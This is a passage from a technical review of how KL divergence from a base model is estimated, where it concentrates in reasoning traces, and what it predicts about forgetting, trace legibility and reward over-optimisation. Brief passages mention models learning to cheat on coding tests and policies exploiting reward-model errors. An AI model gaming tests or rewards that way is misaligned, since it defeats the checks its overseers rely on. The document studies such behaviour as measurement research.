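k3, which they applied to whole continuations rather than token by token, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute the low average to numerical instability. The wide spread came from continuations that the trained model hardly ever wrote but the original model often did, mostly negative reviews.

The better estimator also made training steadier. Reward and KL varied much less across five runs when Amini and colleagues calculated the penalty with it instead of k1. They then trained 18 models with each estimator at various penalty strengths. The new estimator produced 76% of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL.

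The extra arithmetic is small, but the memory use can be large. A trace of 10,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 130,000 involves 1.3 billion probabilities per model, and a training program that differentiates through them has to store them. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, propose a version that uses less memory by computing the exact sum over only the $k$ most probable tokens under the policy.

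Dropping the other tokens can make the estimate very wrong. In an earlier example, the base gave a plain word a probability of 0.9 and ten odd words 0.01 each, while the policy gave the plain word 0.5 and the odd words 0.05 each. The true KL is 0.51 nats. If we keep only the most probable token, the sum is −0.29, which is impossible for a KL and leaves out the policy's shift toward odd words. Keeping six tokens gives only 0.11.

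Zhang and Ba correct this by drawing one extra token from those left out and weighting its log-ratio by their total probability, which makes the estimator unbiased for any $k$. In the example, it gives 0.51 even when $k=1$, because all the odd words have the same log-ratio.

The correction may not matter much for training. Zhang and Ba trained Qwen2.5-3B, a purely pretrained model, to answer questions with a search engine, using $k=32$ and a forward KL penalty. Average accuracy on seven question sets was 42.3% with the extra token and 42.2% without it. But a researcher looking for rare, strange tokens has more reason to keep the correction, since these scores measure how well the model learned.

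### A correct value can have the wrong gradient

During training, the penalty's gradient matters more than its value, because the gradient determines how the penalty changes the model's weights. Those weights affect KL both by setting each token's log-ratio and by determining which tokens the policy samples. Automatic differentiation of a sampled estimate accounts only for the log-ratios.

Programmers add the penalty to either the loss or the reward. If it is in the loss, the software differentiates the estimate directly. If it is in the reward, the software subtracts the estimate from the score as a fixed number, and the reinforcement learning algorithm then makes tokens with a high penalty less likely.

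*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows what happens when each estimator is used in the loss. With k1, the reference's log-probability doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so it disappears from the gradient, and the gradient that remains averages zero. The program can therefore log a good estimate of KL while the penalty only adds noise to training.

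k2 has the wrong value but the right gradient. k3 has the right value, but its gradient is that of a forward KL at each position, averaged over text the policy wrote. The whole effect comes from the term $r-1$, which Schulman added only to reduce noise. Doubling that term would leave the average value of the estimate unchanged and double the strength of the penalty.

The table below shows the consequences in the two-token example. Each number is the expected derivative of the penalty with respect to the log-odds of the more likely token. A positive number means that the penalty pulls the policy from 0.8 back towards the reference's 0.5. The last column gives the training results from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), which didn't test k2.

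| Penalty | Pull towards the reference | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.222 | Stable |
| k2 in the loss | 0.222 | Not tested |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable at some penalty strengths |
| k3 in the loss | 0.300 | Stable |
| k3 in the reward | −0.078 | Partial or complete collapse |

The negative number means that including k3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference. k3 is higher for the less likely token (0.584 against 0.095), so the algorithm penalises that token more and makes it even less likely.

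Using k1 in the reward penalises strange words more strongly than using k3 in the loss, which is the usual choice in GRPO. k1 penalises a sampled token in proportion to its log-ratio, while k3's factor is $1-r$, which never exceeds 1. Suppose the policy gives a word a probability of 0.5. If the reference gives it 0.01, the factors are 3.9 for k1 and 0.98 for k3. If the reference gives it one in a million, k1's factor rises to 13.1, but k3's is still just under 1. The k3 penalty is therefore almost the same for an unusual word as for a bizarre one. DeepSeek-R1's training used this GRPO recipe.

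At the other extreme, k3's factor can be very large when the policy samples a token that it gives a much lower probability than the reference does. If the policy gives the token a probability of 0.001 and the reference gives it 0.5, the factor is −499, compared with −6.2 for k1. Liu and colleagues point out that such tokens can cause explosive updates.

### What happened in training

Tang and Munos first tested the penalties on a toy policy with 100 possible outputs. When they tried to minimise KL alone, KL rose with k1 in the loss, and with k3 in the loss it fell more slowly than with the correct gradient. When they added a reward, the k3 penalty led to a different final policy, the one optimal under a forward KL penalty.

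Tang and Munos then trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 7,500 mathematics problems. With a weak penalty of $\beta=0.001$, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient achieved much the same reward for a given KL. They suspect that this is because the policy stayed close to the reference, where forward and reverse KL are nearly equal. k1 in the loss did worst, reaching any given reward at a higher KL. In another experiment, they trained the 8B model to imitate a 70B model by minimising the KL between them, which was large at the start. The correct gradient reduced the KL steadily, but k3 in the loss reduced it only a little. The choice of penalty may therefore matter most in long runs, where the policy has time to move far from its reference.

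Shah and colleagues found that, even in fairly short runs, using k1 in the reward led to better models than using k3 in the loss, though both gave stable training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, which is purely pretrained, and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH problem set, with answers of up to 1,024 tokens and values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. At $\beta=0.05$, Qwen's scores with k1 were on average 6% higher in relative terms than with k3 on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%.

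The two penalties also produced different kinds of drift. In the Qwen runs, forward KL from the base stayed lower with k3 in the loss, and the policy's entropy stayed lower with k1 in the reward. Shah and colleagues say neither measurement explains the gap in scores. But entropy is one of the two terms in KL, so two runs with the same $\beta$ and the same base can end up with different combinations of how unlikely the outputs are under the base and how certain the policy is.

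The direction of the entropy effect is not settled. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with $\beta=0.5$ and found slightly higher entropy with k2 in the loss than with k3, although in their analysis k2 in the loss has the same expected gradient as k1 in the reward. Zhang and Ba's results agree with those of Shah and colleagues, with forward KL keeping entropy higher than reverse KL for most of training. Liu and colleagues used a different model and different problems, and either difference might explain the disagreement. They also confirmed that k1 in the loss is useless, since those runs were almost indistinguishable from runs with no penalty.

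Noise in the gradient can matter as much as its direction. In Zhang and Ba's question-answering task, replacing k3 in the loss with a top-$k$ forward KL raised average accuracy from 34.8% to 42.3%. Both penalties approximate the same forward KL gradient, so the gain probably comes from the top-$k$ version's lower noise.

### Penalising a token for what follows it

Even a correct gradient for each token's KL omits that token's effect on later tokens. Suppose one ordinary-looking word leads the policy into 200 tokens of private shorthand, each with a log-ratio of 2 nats. Treating every token separately penalizes the shorthand but not the word that led to it. The true gradient of the whole trace's KL would also count the 400 nats that follow against that word.

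*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* adds this missing part by giving each token a penalty based on its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens. In tests on purely pretrained Qwen3 models, this method kept the policy closer to its reference than the usual penalties in the loss did, and the policy's entropy was higher. In the main large-model experiment, the model trained this way also solved more problems within 16 attempts. Tang and Munos likewise found that KL fell faster in their imitation experiment when the gradient covered the whole trace.

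Zhang and Ba argue for the opposite choice in reasoning tasks, where traces are long and the reward is already reliable. They cite results on the search task, where WARP, which penalizes the whole trace, averaged 10.6% and ordinary GRPO averaged 31.2%. But WARP is a separate method, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

Two training logs can both show a "KL penalty" with the same $\beta$ even though one penalty had no effect, acted on forward KL, or did not account for how each token affected later ones. Researchers who compare the readability of traces from runs with and without a penalty need to report which penalty they used, because a null result from k1 in the loss would not show whether limiting KL helps.

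### Sampling from a different distribution

All three estimators assume that the tokens come from the policy whose probabilities go into the formula. This assumption often fails in training, because it is faster to generate a large batch of traces and reuse it while the weights change. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, which documents one k3 implementation, warns that if the tokens come from any other source, the result is still a nonnegative divergence but no longer estimates KL in either direction.

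Changing the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more or less random, has the same effect. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, so the policy in the two-token example would write its tokens with probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. The weights and the reference stay the same, but the true KL rises from 0.193 nats to 0.47. If a researcher samples at this temperature but scores the text with the original probabilities, k1 averages 0.39 nats and k3 averages 0.12.

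### What a published figure must state

To compare a KL figure with one from another study, a reader needs to know:

- **Direction.** A study should give this as a formula, because the names vary. Tang and Munos, for instance, call the forward KL behind k3's gradient "reverse KL".
- **Estimator.** For a top-$k$ sum, this includes the value of $k$ and what happens to the remaining tokens. For a training penalty, it includes whether the estimate goes in the reward or the loss.
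- **Reference model.** This means the exact checkpoint, whether it is purely pretrained or instruction-tuned, and whether it changes during the run, as DeepSeek's did. Zhang and Ba use a running average of the policy's own recent weights, so KL from their reference shows only how far the policy has moved lately.
- **Prompts.** KL depends on what the models are asked to write. In Amini and colleagues' test, the spread of the k3 estimates was far larger for neutral and negative review openings than for positive ones.
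- **Sampling temperature.** The same temperature should apply to the sampling and to the policy's probabilities in the formula. If the aim is to measure what people read, it should also be the temperature at which they will use the model.
- **Per token or per trace.** A per-trace figure needs the average length beside it, and a per-token figure needs the method of averaging.

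## Where in a reasoning trace does the divergence occur?

RLVR leaves most next-token distributions almost unchanged and alters a small minority a great deal, so an average KL per token does not describe a trace well. Many of the altered distributions produce wording that a reader would find unremarkable.

### Comparing two models at every position

Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team mapped these changes in *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) by comparing Qwen2.5-32B, a purely pretrained base model, with two RLVR-trained versions. One was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and lets each update raise a token's probability further than standard GRPO does. The other, SimpleRL, was trained with a more tightly constrained GRPO recipe.

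Each trained model wrote 32 responses to every AIME 2024 problem, a response being the reasoning trace plus the final answer. At every position, the researchers gave both models the same preceding text and compared their probabilities for the next token. They used Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+\pi)$$

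The team preferred Jensen–Shannon divergence to KL because it is symmetric, so there is no direction to choose, and because it never exceeds $\ln 2$ (0.69 nats), so a few extreme positions cannot dominate an average. It also stays finite when one model assigns zero probability to a token that the other might produce. This mattered because the team sampled with a top-p of 0.7, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches 70% and discards the rest. KL would be infinite wherever the policy kept a token that the base had discarded.

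The upper limit on JS divergence is a drawback for anyone interested in legibility. If the policy always writes the same one of four wordings that are equally likely under the base, the JS divergence is 0.38 nats and the KL is 1.39. If it always writes a word that has a probability of 0.001 under the base, the JS divergence is 0.69 and the KL is 6.91. JS divergence therefore shows where two models disagree, but it shrinks the gap between a harmless preference and a bizarre word.

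Discarding the less likely tokens also hides some cases where the policy has become more certain than the base model. If a token has probability 0.75 under the base and 0.99 under the policy, it is the only token kept for either model, so the measured divergence is zero even though the KL between the full distributions is 0.24 nats. The team repeated the analysis with full distributions and still found almost no divergence at the great majority of positions.

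### Most positions barely change

Divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions with DAPO and more than 98% with SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions. Average divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose modestly towards the end. Meng and colleagues link the early peak to choosing an approach, and the later rise to how the model formats its answer and when it stops. Individual responses were much less regular, with spikes scattered throughout.

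The team then looked at positions where JS divergence exceeded 0.1, roughly the value produced when the probability of "so" rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and that of "thus" falls from 0.5 to 0.1. At these positions, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. In roughly 30% of cases it was already the base model's most likely token, so training had changed the probabilities but not which token ranked first.

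At positions that changed appreciably, only about 5% of DAPO's first choices had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. Fewer than 17% of positions changed this much under DAPO, so such unlikely choices make up less than 1% of a response. That could still be 85 tokens in 10,000, enough to ruin a passage if they were strange and close together.

"The" was one of the most common tokens at high-divergence positions, but the great majority of its occurrences showed little divergence, so a list of words would not identify the changed positions. The changes also became more concentrated as training went on. In a DAPO run on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95th and 99th percentiles of divergence grew faster than the lower ones.

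Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, found similar sparsity in four smaller pairs of Qwen models. The trained model's first choice differed from the base model's at 1–4% of positions. At those positions, it ranked about second in the base model's list on average. It fell outside the base model's top five at no more than 0.12% of positions. But they scored text that the base model had written, so their comparison would miss any odd phrasing that a trained model tends to drift into when it writes its own text.

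### Swapping tokens between the models

To test whether these few positions matter, Meng and colleagues generated each response using both models. At each position, they computed the JS divergence between the models' next-token distributions. If it was above a threshold (0.03 for SimpleRL on AIME 2024), they took the next token from the trained model; otherwise, they took it from the base model. After a set number of tokens from the trained model, the base model finished the response alone, and they checked the answer. They also ran the reverse experiment, in which the trained model wrote the response and the base model supplied tokens at high-divergence positions.

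| Problems | Trained model | Who writes most of the response | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Trained model | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Trained model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
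| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Trained model | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |

On AIME 2024, 38 tokens from SimpleRL were enough to raise the base model to SimpleRL's accuracy, and 29 tokens from the base model were enough to make SimpleRL lose that accuracy. These counts exclude interventions that left the token unchanged. In the 38-token case, the program intervened 75 times in total. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of interventions grew, so the gain did not depend on a single token. When the researchers replaced tokens at random positions instead, accuracy rose much more slowly.

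Most of the base model's substitutions looked reasonable. Meng and colleagues remark that two tokens can seem interchangeable to a human reader yet lead the model to different continuations. They base this on the swapped pairs and did not test it with readers.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) sampled responses from the purely pretrained Qwen3-4B-Base, but used the token from a version they had trained with GRPO wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. They then sorted the replacements by type in 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Of the 9,099 replacements that changed the text, 74.7% were ordinary changes of wording, such as paraphrases, and another 11.8% concerned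 mathematical formatting. Conspicuous words such as "Alright" and "Wait" made up about 2%.

A reader checking one position at a time could therefore miss much of the divergence. It would be noticeable in complete responses, because each token taken from the trained model changes what the base model writes next. The mixed responses averaged 6,217 tokens, almost twice the base model's 3,248 and close to the trained model's 6,504. KL at later positions could still stay low, because it compares only how the two models would continue the text already there.

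### How much depends on the opening

The early peak can be very narrow. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) measured KL in both directions and found that it peaked within the first two tokens and stayed small afterwards. In Qwen3-14B, RLVR raised the probability of the preferred opening, "Alright,", from 0.04 to 0.58. That change alone adds at least 1.2 nats of reverse KL without making the trace harder to follow.

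Openings like this can greatly affect accuracy. Another base model, Olmo-3-7B, solved 42% of the problems in the MATH-500 test set, and 78% when the researchers made it begin with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". Its RLVR-trained counterpart scored 75%. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect on the harder AIME problems, where starting with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain from RLVR and later replacements added more. Those replacements were fairly spread out, with 26% in the first fifth of the response. How much the opening matters seems to depend on the model and on how hard the problems are.

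The opening word need not mean anything useful. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in the last phase of Olmo's pretraining data. Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of the data and repeated that phase of training on the edited sample. When they made the new model begin with "Chicken", it solved 37% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 2% for a model trained on the unedited sample. "Chicken" was about as good as "okay" at getting this model to reason.

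### Forking tokens

Much of the change occurs where the base model's next-token entropy is high. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy at more than a million positions in responses to AIME problems by Qwen3-8B, a finished reasoning model. Just over half of the positions had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and a fifth had more than 0.672, roughly that of an even choice between two tokens. Entropy was highest at words that set the direction of an argument, such as "however", "because" and "suppose", which the paper calls forking tokens. Word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions had the lowest entropy.

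"Beyond the 80/20 Rule" also reports training Qwen3 base models with DAPO, using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy for the update. The 32B model scored 63.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.8% when all tokens were used. The 8B model scored about the same either way, but much worse when trained only on the other 80%. The high-entropy positions also stayed largely the same during RLVR. At the end of a run on the 14B model, about 87% of the positions in the top 20% by entropy were also in the base model's top 20%.

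The same KL can therefore mean different things at different positions. If the policy only becomes more certain of the base model's most likely word, the KL can't exceed the base model's entropy at that position. Where that entropy is below 0.01 nats, almost any noticeable KL must come from the policy shifting probability to a less likely word. At a fork, where several ordinary words are likely, a KL of 0.67 nats or more may show only that the policy has settled on one of them.

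In the Qwen Pilot Team's comparison, SimpleRL's changes fell mostly at high-entropy positions, while DAPO also overrode predictions to which the base model had assigned high probability. Those high-probability predictions are the better place to look for text that a reader would find strange. A sampling experiment by Wang, Yu and colleagues supports this, since extra randomness at high-entropy positions could improve Qwen3-8B's scores, but at other positions it could make the model write nonsense.

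### Relaxing the penalty at critical tokens

If a few uncertain positions decide the answer, an ordinary KL penalty may keep the policy from changing exactly where it needs to. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, tested this on addition. They trained a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step in a fixed format, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit sums. The reward was 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise.

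The model's failures mostly came from a few positions where it had to handle the extra digit. It might drop a digit while copying a number, for example, because it was treating the number as shorter than it was. Vassoyan and colleagues call a token critical if an error there almost always ruins the answer and the pretrained model is much less certain there than elsewhere. They multiplied each token's log-ratio in the penalty by a weight based on that certainty:

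$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[J^{\,b}\,\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right],\qquad J=\frac{H_{\max}-H(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{H_{\max}}$$

$J$, the pretrained model's certainty about the next token, ranges from 0 when every token is equally likely to 1 when one token has all the probability. With the exponent $b$ set to 150, the weight falls steeply as certainty drops. It preserves 86% of the penalty at a certainty of 0.999, but less than a billionth at 0.87. In the seven-digit model, certainty was on average 0.13 lower at critical tokens than elsewhere, so the penalty there nearly vanished.

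The model learned eight-digit addition significantly better with the weighted penalty than with the standard one. Under the standard penalty, the probability of the correct token at critical positions often fell back to its starting value. The weighted penalty kept its advantage for exponents from 10 to 500, though with wide error margins, and performance dropped sharply at 10,000.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, applied a similar idea to reasoning models with up to 30 billion parameters. Their method, Archer, uses a weaker KL penalty on the high-entropy tokens of each response and a stronger one on the rest. Archer beat GRPO on mathematics and code. In their tests, a uniform penalty slowed learning, and removing the penalty made training collapse. Archer also allows larger updates at high-entropy tokens, so the KL weighting may not explain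 the whole gain.

These methods keep the penalty strong where the base model is confident, which is where a departure is most likely to look odd. However, they could fail on text that is already garbled. The base model may be uncertain about what follows such text, and the weighting would then relax the penalty where it is most needed. The addition task cannot test this because it contains no prose.

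### What an average hides

A per-token average can hide a few strange tokens, as the earlier example of ten odd tokens showed, but other summaries can reveal them. The table compares three 10,000-token traces with the same average KL. Two of them contain 50 garbled tokens at 5 nats each and match the base model everywhere else. The garbled tokens are consecutive in one trace and evenly spaced in the other. In the third trace, every token has a harmless shift of 0.025 nats.

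| Summary of per-token KL | 50 garbled tokens in a row | 50 garbled tokens evenly spaced | Slight shift everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 99th percentile | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 99.9th percentile | 5 | 5 | 0.025 |
| Mean of the highest 1% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.025 |
| Longest run above 1 nat | 50 tokens | 1 token | 0 tokens |
| Highest mean over any 50 tokens | 5 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

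An upper quantile works only if it is high enough. The garbled tokens make up 0.5% of the trace, so the 99th percentile misses them and ranks the harmless trace as worse. The mean of the highest 1% of per-token KL values is safer because it includes every token in that tail.

Neither of these distinguishes the first two traces, which could be very different to read. A reader may be able to guess an isolated odd word from its sentence, but 50 in a row would make a couple of sentences unreadable. The length of the longest run of odd words does distinguish the traces, although one ordinary comma in the middle of a garbled passage would split the run in two. A sliding window allows for such gaps.

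*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) measures a model's confidence over a sliding window of tokens to judge whether its answer is likely to be right. The average of the least confident tenth of windows separated correct from incorrect traces better than the average over the whole trace. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a similar measure became less useful as the window grew, then more useful again. Researchers measuring KL over windows should therefore report the window length, and preferably try several.

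High KL in the top 1% of tokens may still be harmless. Suppose there are a hundred positions where the base model finds twelve words equally likely and the policy always picks the same one. Those positions would give the same mean for the top 1% as the garbled tokens do. The earlier check against the base's entropy excludes these cases if it is applied at each position and counts only the KL above that entropy. However, this excess KL will be too low in passages where the base is very uncertain, which may include garbled ones.

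Recording the log-ratio of the token the policy wrote also helps, because KL at a position doesn't depend on which token was written there. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), also by the Qwen Pilot Team, found that the distribution of per-token KL was nearly identical in text written by the base model and text written by the trained model, while the log-ratios clearly differed. In a token-swapping experiment, choosing positions by log-ratio restored the trained model's accuracy with about 10% of tokens replaced. Choosing by KL took more replacements, and choosing by entropy took more still.

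The trace and the answer need separate KL figures, particularly because divergence tends to rise near the end of a response. If a 10,000-token trace averages 0.01 nats per token and a 300-token answer averages 0.5, the whole response averages 0.024, and 60% of its KL comes from the answer, which is only 3% of the text. *Features as Rewards* (2026) makes a similar split, reporting mean KL separately for factual claims that a check supported and for those it did not. When the answer is a program, as in runs where a model learns to cheat on coding tests, a single figure would also mix changes in the reasoning with changes in the code.

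## What has KL from the base been shown to predict?

The strongest evidence for KL from the base is as a predictor of catastrophic forgetting. A model that learns a new task often gets worse at things it could already do. Ordinary benchmarks measure this loss independently of KL, so researchers can test whether KL predicts it. There is no comparable evidence for legibility, but the forgetting studies show what gathering it would require.

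### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. They trained some copies with SFT and others with GRPO, using a reward for success and no KL penalty. They varied settings such as the learning rate to get dozens of models, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, instruction following and programming. At the same score on the new task, the GRPO models kept much more of their earlier ability than the SFT models.

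Finding out why required more training runs than is practical with large models, so they built a small image task. They first trained a network to classify pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, then trained it further only to tell odd digits from even ones. The network answered by naming a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, much as many different traces can lead to the same answer. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. They had about 500 runs per method, counting checkpoints saved partway through training.

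For each run, they measured forward KL from the base on the digit images from the new task. RL and SFT runs fell on the same curve relating forgetting to KL, and a quadratic function of KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Reverse KL gave an R² of 0.93, while the size of the change in the network's weights or internal activations gave 0.34 to 0.58.

In the language models, the same kind of fit had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the estimates, noting that the errors of the fit average zero. But the errors of any least-squares fit with a constant term average zero, so factors other than noise could also contribute to the difference.

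A curve like this could arise just because harder training raises both KL and forgetting. To test for that, the researchers worked out which fully correct labelling of the digits was closest to the base in KL, and trained the network on it with SFT. This network forgot less than the RL ones did. This is stronger evidence than the curve because the researchers changed KL deliberately and forgetting changed with it.

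### Why RL tends to stay close to the base

RL is on-policy, meaning the model learns from text it has just written. RL can only reinforce outputs the model already produces, so the model tends to settle on correct answers that were fairly likely under the base model. SFT pulls the model towards whatever answers the training set contains.

Suppose that, for an image of an even digit, the base network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02. RL rewards all the even labels equally. If their probabilities grow in proportion, each reaches 0.2, and the reverse KL from the base is 0.11 nats. In one of the SFT runs, the training label for every even image was 0. A network that learns this perfectly has a KL of 1.71 nats, although both networks are always right. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient RL converges to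 the always-correct policy closest in KL to its starting point. Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the outcome of a real run.

They also tested whether RL causes less forgetting because it trains on wrong answers as well as right ones. A version of RL that trained only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that trained on a fixed set of right and wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

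But on-policy data is not sufficient. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself. The copy has seen extra information, such as feedback, and corrects the model's own output token by token. Training on mathematics raised the model's score on competition problems from 33% to 56%, but further training on science, tool use and coding lowered it to 34%. The model trained with GRPO ended above the base in every category. The self-distilled model's responses also drifted further than the GRPO model's, which fits the link between drift and forgetting.

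The digit example also shows why this record does not carry over to legibility. The SFT network always picks one of five equally likely labels, so all of its 1.71 nats of KL come from lost entropy. That loss accompanied forgetting, but someone reading a single trace could not notice it.

### A weaker correlation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but in their experiments KL predicted the amount of forgetting much less well. They compared GRPO with ordinary SFT, which used answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, and with "Self-SFT", which used the base's own correct answers. The table gives their results for two small instruction-tuned models. Each cell shows forward KL from the base on the new task, then the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

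| Base model | New task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Instruction following | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | General knowledge | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Arithmetic puzzles | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Instruction following | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | General knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
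| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Arithmetic puzzles | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

The correlation between KL and forgetting over these 18 runs is 0.52 (linear R² = 0.27). GRPO has the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every row. But of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the higher KL had less forgetting in four of the six rows. Without the GRPO runs, the correlation drops to 0.37.

The table mixes tasks, which may be part of the explanation. After self-SFT, the Qwen model lost 14 points at a KL of 3 on general knowledge and 19.5 points at a KL of 896 on arithmetic puzzles. Figures in the hundreds must be totals for whole responses, so they depend on length. The image network, by contrast, had one task and gave one-word answers.

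The amount of data differs too. Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from 100 examples, and with 18 runs, a correlation of 0.52 is compatible with a true value from about 0.07 to 0.79. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve, which fits the same data at least as well as a straight line would. The two results may therefore conflict less than they seem to. But using KL to gauge legibility would mean comparing different models on different tasks, which is closer to the comparison in the table than to the experiment on the image network.

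### Later tests

Later work has had mixed results, and much of it is too limited to settle whether KL predicts forgetting. Some papers simply assume that it does. *GFT* (2026), for example, uses average KL on the training data as a proxy for forgetting.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured KL and forgetting after training on new documents. For synthetic news stories, the correlations between the two were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. For biomedical articles, three of the four were negative, down to −0.55. Each correlation came from only six models, so its magnitude would have to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant.

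Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared GRPO with a method that changes a model's weights at random and keeps what works. Under the random method, KL rose during training as an earlier skill declined. KL was not associated with the earlier skill in the models trained with GRPO, but those models had hardly forgotten anything, so there was little forgetting for KL to predict.

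*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct counterexample, using the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as *RL's Razor*. The RL model had a larger KL from the base than the SFT model but still kept more of its earlier skills. However, the researchers measured KL on the old tasks and started RL from the SFT model, so the experiment doesn't test the same relation as *RL's Razor*.

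The contrast between RL and SFT may be less sharp than it first appeared. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) revisited the settings of a later self-distillation paper by Shenfeld and co-authors, and reports difficulty reproducing as much forgetting under SFT as that paper found. It also describes SFT runs that made similar gains on the new task but differed greatly in what they retained. If that holds more widely, it matters for KL, because much of the correlation in the table comes from the gap between GRPO and SFT.

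There is some evidence for a threshold. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tried 48 ways of fine-tuning a Mistral model, most of which gave a KL between 0.02 and 0.3 per token. Beyond about 0.3, the model's helpfulness score collapsed.

A proved limit also exists, but it needs KL on the old task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives it from a standard inequality. If success scores 1 and failure 0, the average score on the old task can fall by at most

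$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the total for a whole response. At 0.02 nats, the score can fall by no more than 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit reaches 100 points and rules nothing out.

The same inequality applies to any score from 0 to 1 that depends only on the text, including a legibility score, so a small enough KL guarantees that traces stay about as legible on average as the base's. But for traces of 10,000 tokens, guaranteeing that the average score changes by no more than 0.1 would require an average KL of 0.000002 nats per token, far below what any useful training run is likely to produce.

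### KL and reward over-optimisation

Researchers plotted KL against a separately measured outcome well before they used KL to study forgetting. When a policy learns from a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, it can exploit that network's mistakes. The predicted reward then keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying for huge numbers of human ratings. A large "gold" reward model took the place of the human judges, and smaller proxy models learned from its choices. The researchers then optimised against a proxy, either with RL or with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one that scores highest. With $d$ for the square root of KL from the starting model (a GPT-3 model after SFT), the gold reward followed

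$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$.

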